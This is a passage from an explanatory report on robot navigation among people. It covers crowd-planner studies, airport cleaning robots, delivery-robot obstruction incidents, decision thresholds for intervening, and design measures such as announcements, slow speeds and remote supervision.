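The comparison of unsafe runs, 63% for the other planner and 19% for the cooperative planner, overstates the cooperative planner's advantage because more of its runs took place in sparse crowds. With the same mix of crowds as the other planner and its own failure rate at each density, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. That is still about half the other planner's rate, although the estimate for the densest crowds rests on only a few runs.

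The planner that stopped for any likely collision shows the cost of restraint most clearly. It was always safe, but in a dense crowd it waited for people to leave. It was deliberately basic and could only drive straight ahead, so a cautious robot that could steer might do better. The planner that predicted each person's movement separately could steer, but its excessive caution about people made it less safe. It often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, and it couldn't move precisely enough to do this safely.

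Even the best program needed an emergency stop in about one run in five, which is far too often when the nearest employee is two floors up. The program also depends on people making room, and someone who hasn't seen the robot or can't step aside won't move as the model predicts.

*Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) continued the cooperative approach using Trautman's code. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) trained a policy by trial and error to keep a robot moving through a crowd. When people block the robot's view and it loses track of its position, it heads for places with distinctive features. They report better results than earlier methods in simulation and real settings. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) counts how often a robot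 freezes and how often it disturbs someone at close range from the front. Both counts matter because a robot could avoid freezing by pushing into people's way.

### Cleaning robots at an airport

For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed two floor-cleaning robots in daily commercial use at a major European airport for six hours. The robots, one chest-high and the other hip-high, mostly avoided collisions but disrupted the movement of people around them.

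In one clip, a robot stops directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child, although it would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. Everybody waits a few seconds. When the people start to walk around the robot, it moves too, into the path of the mother, who has to pull her child almost into a run to get past. Nobody can tell whether a stopped robot is giving way or stuck, which Brown and colleagues call the halting problem. Here the restart caused more trouble than the stop, as it came just when people had decided what to do.

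In another clip, a robot heads for a gap in a café queue. The customers move apart to let it through, but it stops, wiggles, turns its wheel both ways and then drives around them. Outside a toilet, a robot passes between travellers and their luggage, then stops in front of the door. Another clean starts at an empty gate, but a crowd of passengers gets off a plane and the robot is stuck among them until a supervisor drives it away.

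The researchers chose clips that were especially revealing, so the study can't show how often such episodes happen. They also stress that the delays were brief and that the airport considered the robots a success. But the robots changed the cleaners' work more than they reduced it. Cleaners had to position and supervise the robots, take over when one got too close to people, and sometimes clean the same floor again.

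Brown and colleagues attribute these problems to a lack of social understanding. A person can see at a glance that a line of people is a queue and that the bags at someone's feet belong to them. An obstacle detector registers only bodies and objects with gaps between them, so making the robot more cautious about collisions wouldn't keep it out of the queue.

### Delivery robots in the way

A robot that stops in the wrong place on a pavement can endanger someone. In September 2025, Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he tried to overtake a delivery robot run by Serve Robotics. He told CBS News (*West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision*, 2025) that the robot followed him when he went right, and that when he went left, it cut him off and braked hard. They collided, and the impact jolted him backwards. He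 was not hurt, but said he would have fallen if he had been on his crutches.

Serve Robotics said that a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had instead made the robot get in the way of a man on a scooter. The robot then came to a full stop, which the company calls its "fail safe state", in front of the moving scooter. The incident is evidence against two simple remedies, making robots more responsive and making them stop. A more responsive robot can move into someone's path if it misjudges which side they will take, and stopping doesn't help if the robot is already in the way.

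An earlier case shows that a robot can endanger people by standing still. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman (2019) describes crossing a four-lane street in Pittsburgh in her power wheelchair while a Starship robot stood motionless on the dropped kerb she needed to reach the pavement. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and she had to force her wheelchair up the full-height kerb beside the robot, at the risk of getting stuck halfway. The robot would still do well in a collision test, because it did not touch her.

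It is unclear how often robots obstruct people. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that a Chicago petition to suspend delivery robots has about 4,400 signatures, and that a councillor in Glendale, California, saw a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person. But in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the manager of Santa Monica's robot programme says complaints are quite rare, although 50 to 100 robots operate there. Neither a petition nor a complaints log shows what share of encounters end in obstruction, and many people who squeeze past a robot will never report it.

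### The case for more responsive robots

Some roboticists consider a robot that only keeps its distance and stops to be badly designed. Brown and colleagues summarise guidelines that Francis and many co-authors published in 2025, after a symposium on how robots should move among people. Under these guidelines, robots should keep a comfortable distance, move legibly and follow social norms. They should also predict what people will do and adjust in advance, taking account of the culture and the place. On this view, a robot should start drifting to one side while a pedestrian is still several metres away, as another pedestrian would.

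Moving aside early conflicts less with low reactivity than it seems to, because a drift of 30 centimetres is a small response and can prevent a hard stop later. The danger is acting early on a wrong prediction, as the West Hollywood robot apparently did. A robot can limit this danger by choosing a side and keeping to it, so that the person can adjust.

Others want robots to help keep order. Edirisinghe (2024), in *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments*, argues that human staff do more than serve people. They also discourage vandalism, queue jumping and noise, and robots that can't do this are not ready to replace them. She tested three designs in public:

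- For 13 days, a shop robot guided customers and admonished those who behaved inappropriately. Many customers and staff had a positive impression of it, but a few customers preferred to have a human do the admonishing.
- For 10 days, a robot in the role of a security guard managed a queue at a public event. Many visitors complied with it and some ignored it.
- For 11 days, a robot in a hat shop made friendly remarks about what customers were doing, to show that it was aware of them. Many liked it, but whether it prevented bad behaviour remained unclear.

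These trials show that people will often accept a polite correction from a robot, but not that robots can stop a determined offender. Appeals to people who deliberately abuse robots have seldom worked. Edirisinghe's principles for the shop robot also include strong restraint. The robot should make polite requests and "zero erroneous admonishments", because accusing an innocent customer is worse than missing a guilty one.

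A third argument is that predictable robots bore people. In *Experiences Developing Socially Acceptable Interactions for a Robotic Trash Barrel*, Yang, Mok and colleagues describe a rubbish bin on wheels that a hidden operator drove around dining areas at Stanford University. In one session it followed a fixed circuit, stopped at every table for 30 seconds and ignored people's gestures. Of the 20 groups it visited, 14 interacted with it. In another session it turned to face people and wiggled for five seconds, and 21 of 22 groups interacted with it. The samples are small, and different people were present on the two days, but the result suggests that a robot gets more attention if it acknowledges people.

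The study doesn't suggest that a robot should be unpredictable. The wiggle was a fixed routine that the robot performed at every occupied table. In a final session, the robot wiggled but also bumped into chairs and got stuck, and only 10 of 18 groups reported a positive interaction, compared with 18 of 22 in the session with wiggling alone. Some called it erratic, while others found its struggles endearing. Several people also said that the robot left too soon and wanted a sign of when it was about to move, which would make it more predictable. Each session lasted only two hours, so the study can't show whether the wiggle would still hold people's attention after a month.

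### How sure a robot should be before it acts

Emergencies are the strongest argument for acting. If someone collapses in front of the guide robot, they could die while it waits to be certain. But people would find the robot intolerable if it treated everyone who bent down to tie a shoelace as a casualty. The earlier calculation for touching a person's shoulder applies here too. If L is the loss from a wrong intervention and G the gain from a right one, both compared with doing nothing, the robot should act only when its probability of being right is above L / (L + G).

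If a wrong intervention does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for intervening is a 90% chance of being right. At exactly 90%, nine right interventions out of ten gain 9 units and the wrong one loses 9, so the robot does no better than if it had stayed still. At 80%, eight right interventions gain 8 units and two wrong ones lose 18.

The threshold depends on the action, as these invented values show:

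| Action | Loss if wrong | Gain if right | Act when at least this sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call staff to someone lying on the floor | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Move off a dropped kerb when a wheelchair approaches | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Ask someone who looks lost if they need help | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Tell someone to go to the back of a queue | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Touch someone to make them move | 100 | 1 | 99% |

Multiplying the gain and the loss by the same factor doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on their ratio. If the queue were blocking an ambulance crew, the gain from intervening might rise tenfold while the loss stayed at 9, and the threshold would then fall from 90% to 47%.

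A robot also needs less certainty to take an action that people can easily undo. Suppose it asks "Are you waiting in this queue?" instead of telling the person to move. If the person's answer corrects 80% of the robot's mistakes, and each corrected mistake carries a loss of 0.5, the average loss from a mistake falls from 9 to 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.2. The threshold is then 2.2/3.2, or 69%. A robot that asks can therefore help more often than one that gives orders, with the same sensors.

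Reaching 90% is hard when the offence is rare. If one visitor in 100 jumps the queue, and the robot's software flags 95% of queue jumpers and 5% of everyone else, then among 10,000 visitors it flags 95 queue jumpers and 495 innocent people. Only 16% of the people it flags have jumped the queue. To reach 90%, the software could flag only about one innocent person in 940. Until it is that accurate, the robot should tell a member of staff and leave the judgement to them.

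The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A robot that pushes through a crowd might save its user a minute but bruise a bystander, and enough saved minutes could outweigh the bruise in the sum. A threshold is therefore useful for choosing among mild actions, but it shouldn't be used to permit a forceful one.

### Usefulness within limits

One way to prevent this is to treat usefulness as the goal and surprise and force as limits. The designer looks for the behaviour that

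- is as useful as possible on average,
- never includes an action that surprises the people it could affect by more than a set amount, and
- never exceeds a set force.

The limit on surprise has to apply to each action, because rare shocks barely change an average. A kick that carries 6.6 bits of surprise adds less than 0.01 bits to the average over 1,000 actions. Emergency braking needs an exemption, since a child's safety matters more than a smooth ride.

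Suppose a group of people outside a shop is blocking the guide robot's way, and the limits are 2 bits of surprise and no deliberate contact. The estimates below are also invented.

| Option | Chance a bystander gave it | Surprise | Contact | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the group | 50% | 1.0 bit | None | 1 |
| Drive through a gap without warning | 10% | 3.3 bits | None | 8 |
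| Nudge someone aside | 5% | 4.3 bits | 20 newtons | 8 |
| Say "Passing on your left", wait two seconds, then go through slowly | 60% | 0.7 bits | None | 7 |

The robot should choose the last option, which uses the same gap as the unannounced drive. The announcement takes a few seconds but brings the surprise within the limit. Restraint therefore reduces usefulness much less if the robot can tell people what it is about to do. For someone who can't hear the announcement, though, the surprise may still be 3.3 bits, so the robot has to use another signal that this person can notice, or wait.

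### Which costs are avoidable

Announcements would address much of the problem with halting. A robot that stops for someone could say "After you", show a steady light and stay still for at least five seconds. The mother at the airport would then have known that the robot was giving way, and it wouldn't have set off as she started walking.

Fixed routes can keep a robot out of places where stopping does the most harm. The operator can mark dropped kerbs, toilet doors and the space in front of café counters as no-stopping zones, which the robot enters only if it can see a clear way out. Running robots at quiet times also helps. The airport's cleaners preferred to use them at night, when gates tend to be less busy. But some floors then stay dirty during the day, and a guide robot with fixed routes can't take a visitor anywhere those routes don't go.

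Driving slowly can reduce freezing, because a slower robot needs less room. At half speed, the guide robot needs a separation distance of 1.6 metres instead of 2.9, so it can keep moving through a crowd that would force a faster robot to stop. The delay is modest if the robot slows only where it has to. Covering 20 metres of a 120-metre trip at half speed adds 20 seconds. The delay may be even smaller in a dense crowd, because *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* found that a higher top speed doesn't shorten trips proportionally when people are in the way.

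A remote human can handle cases that the robot can't interpret. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that almost every delivery-robot company now uses autonomous robots, with human supervisors who step in only when necessary. If each robot needs three minutes of help every two hours, 20 robots take up half of one supervisor's time. But if the supervisor takes 30 seconds to respond, a robot blocking a dropped kerb could leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road as the lights change, so the robot has to be able to move off the kerb by itself.

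Some costs remain whatever the operator does. A wheelchair 70 centimetres wide and a robot 60 centimetres wide can't pass each other on a pavement 1.2 metres wide, however clearly the robot signals. The robot should be the one to back out, and if it can't reverse to a wider spot, it shouldn't use that pavement. People like Marvin can also hold up any robot that reliably gives way.

A restrained robot will also miss some chances to help. If it acts only when it is at least 90% sure, it does nothing whenever it is 85% sure, although it would have been right most of those times. Better sensors and questions that are easy to answer make such cases rarer but don't eliminate them. Some visitors will always find a robot with a short list of actions less interesting than one that improvises.

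Staff will still have to do some of the robot's work, and the operator should count the time they spend on it. If a cleaning robot saves an hour of mopping but staff spend 20 minutes positioning it, rescuing it and re-cleaning the floor, it saves 40 minutes. Passers-by who move their bags or step into the road also do work for the robot, but no one counts their time unless the operator sends someone to watch.
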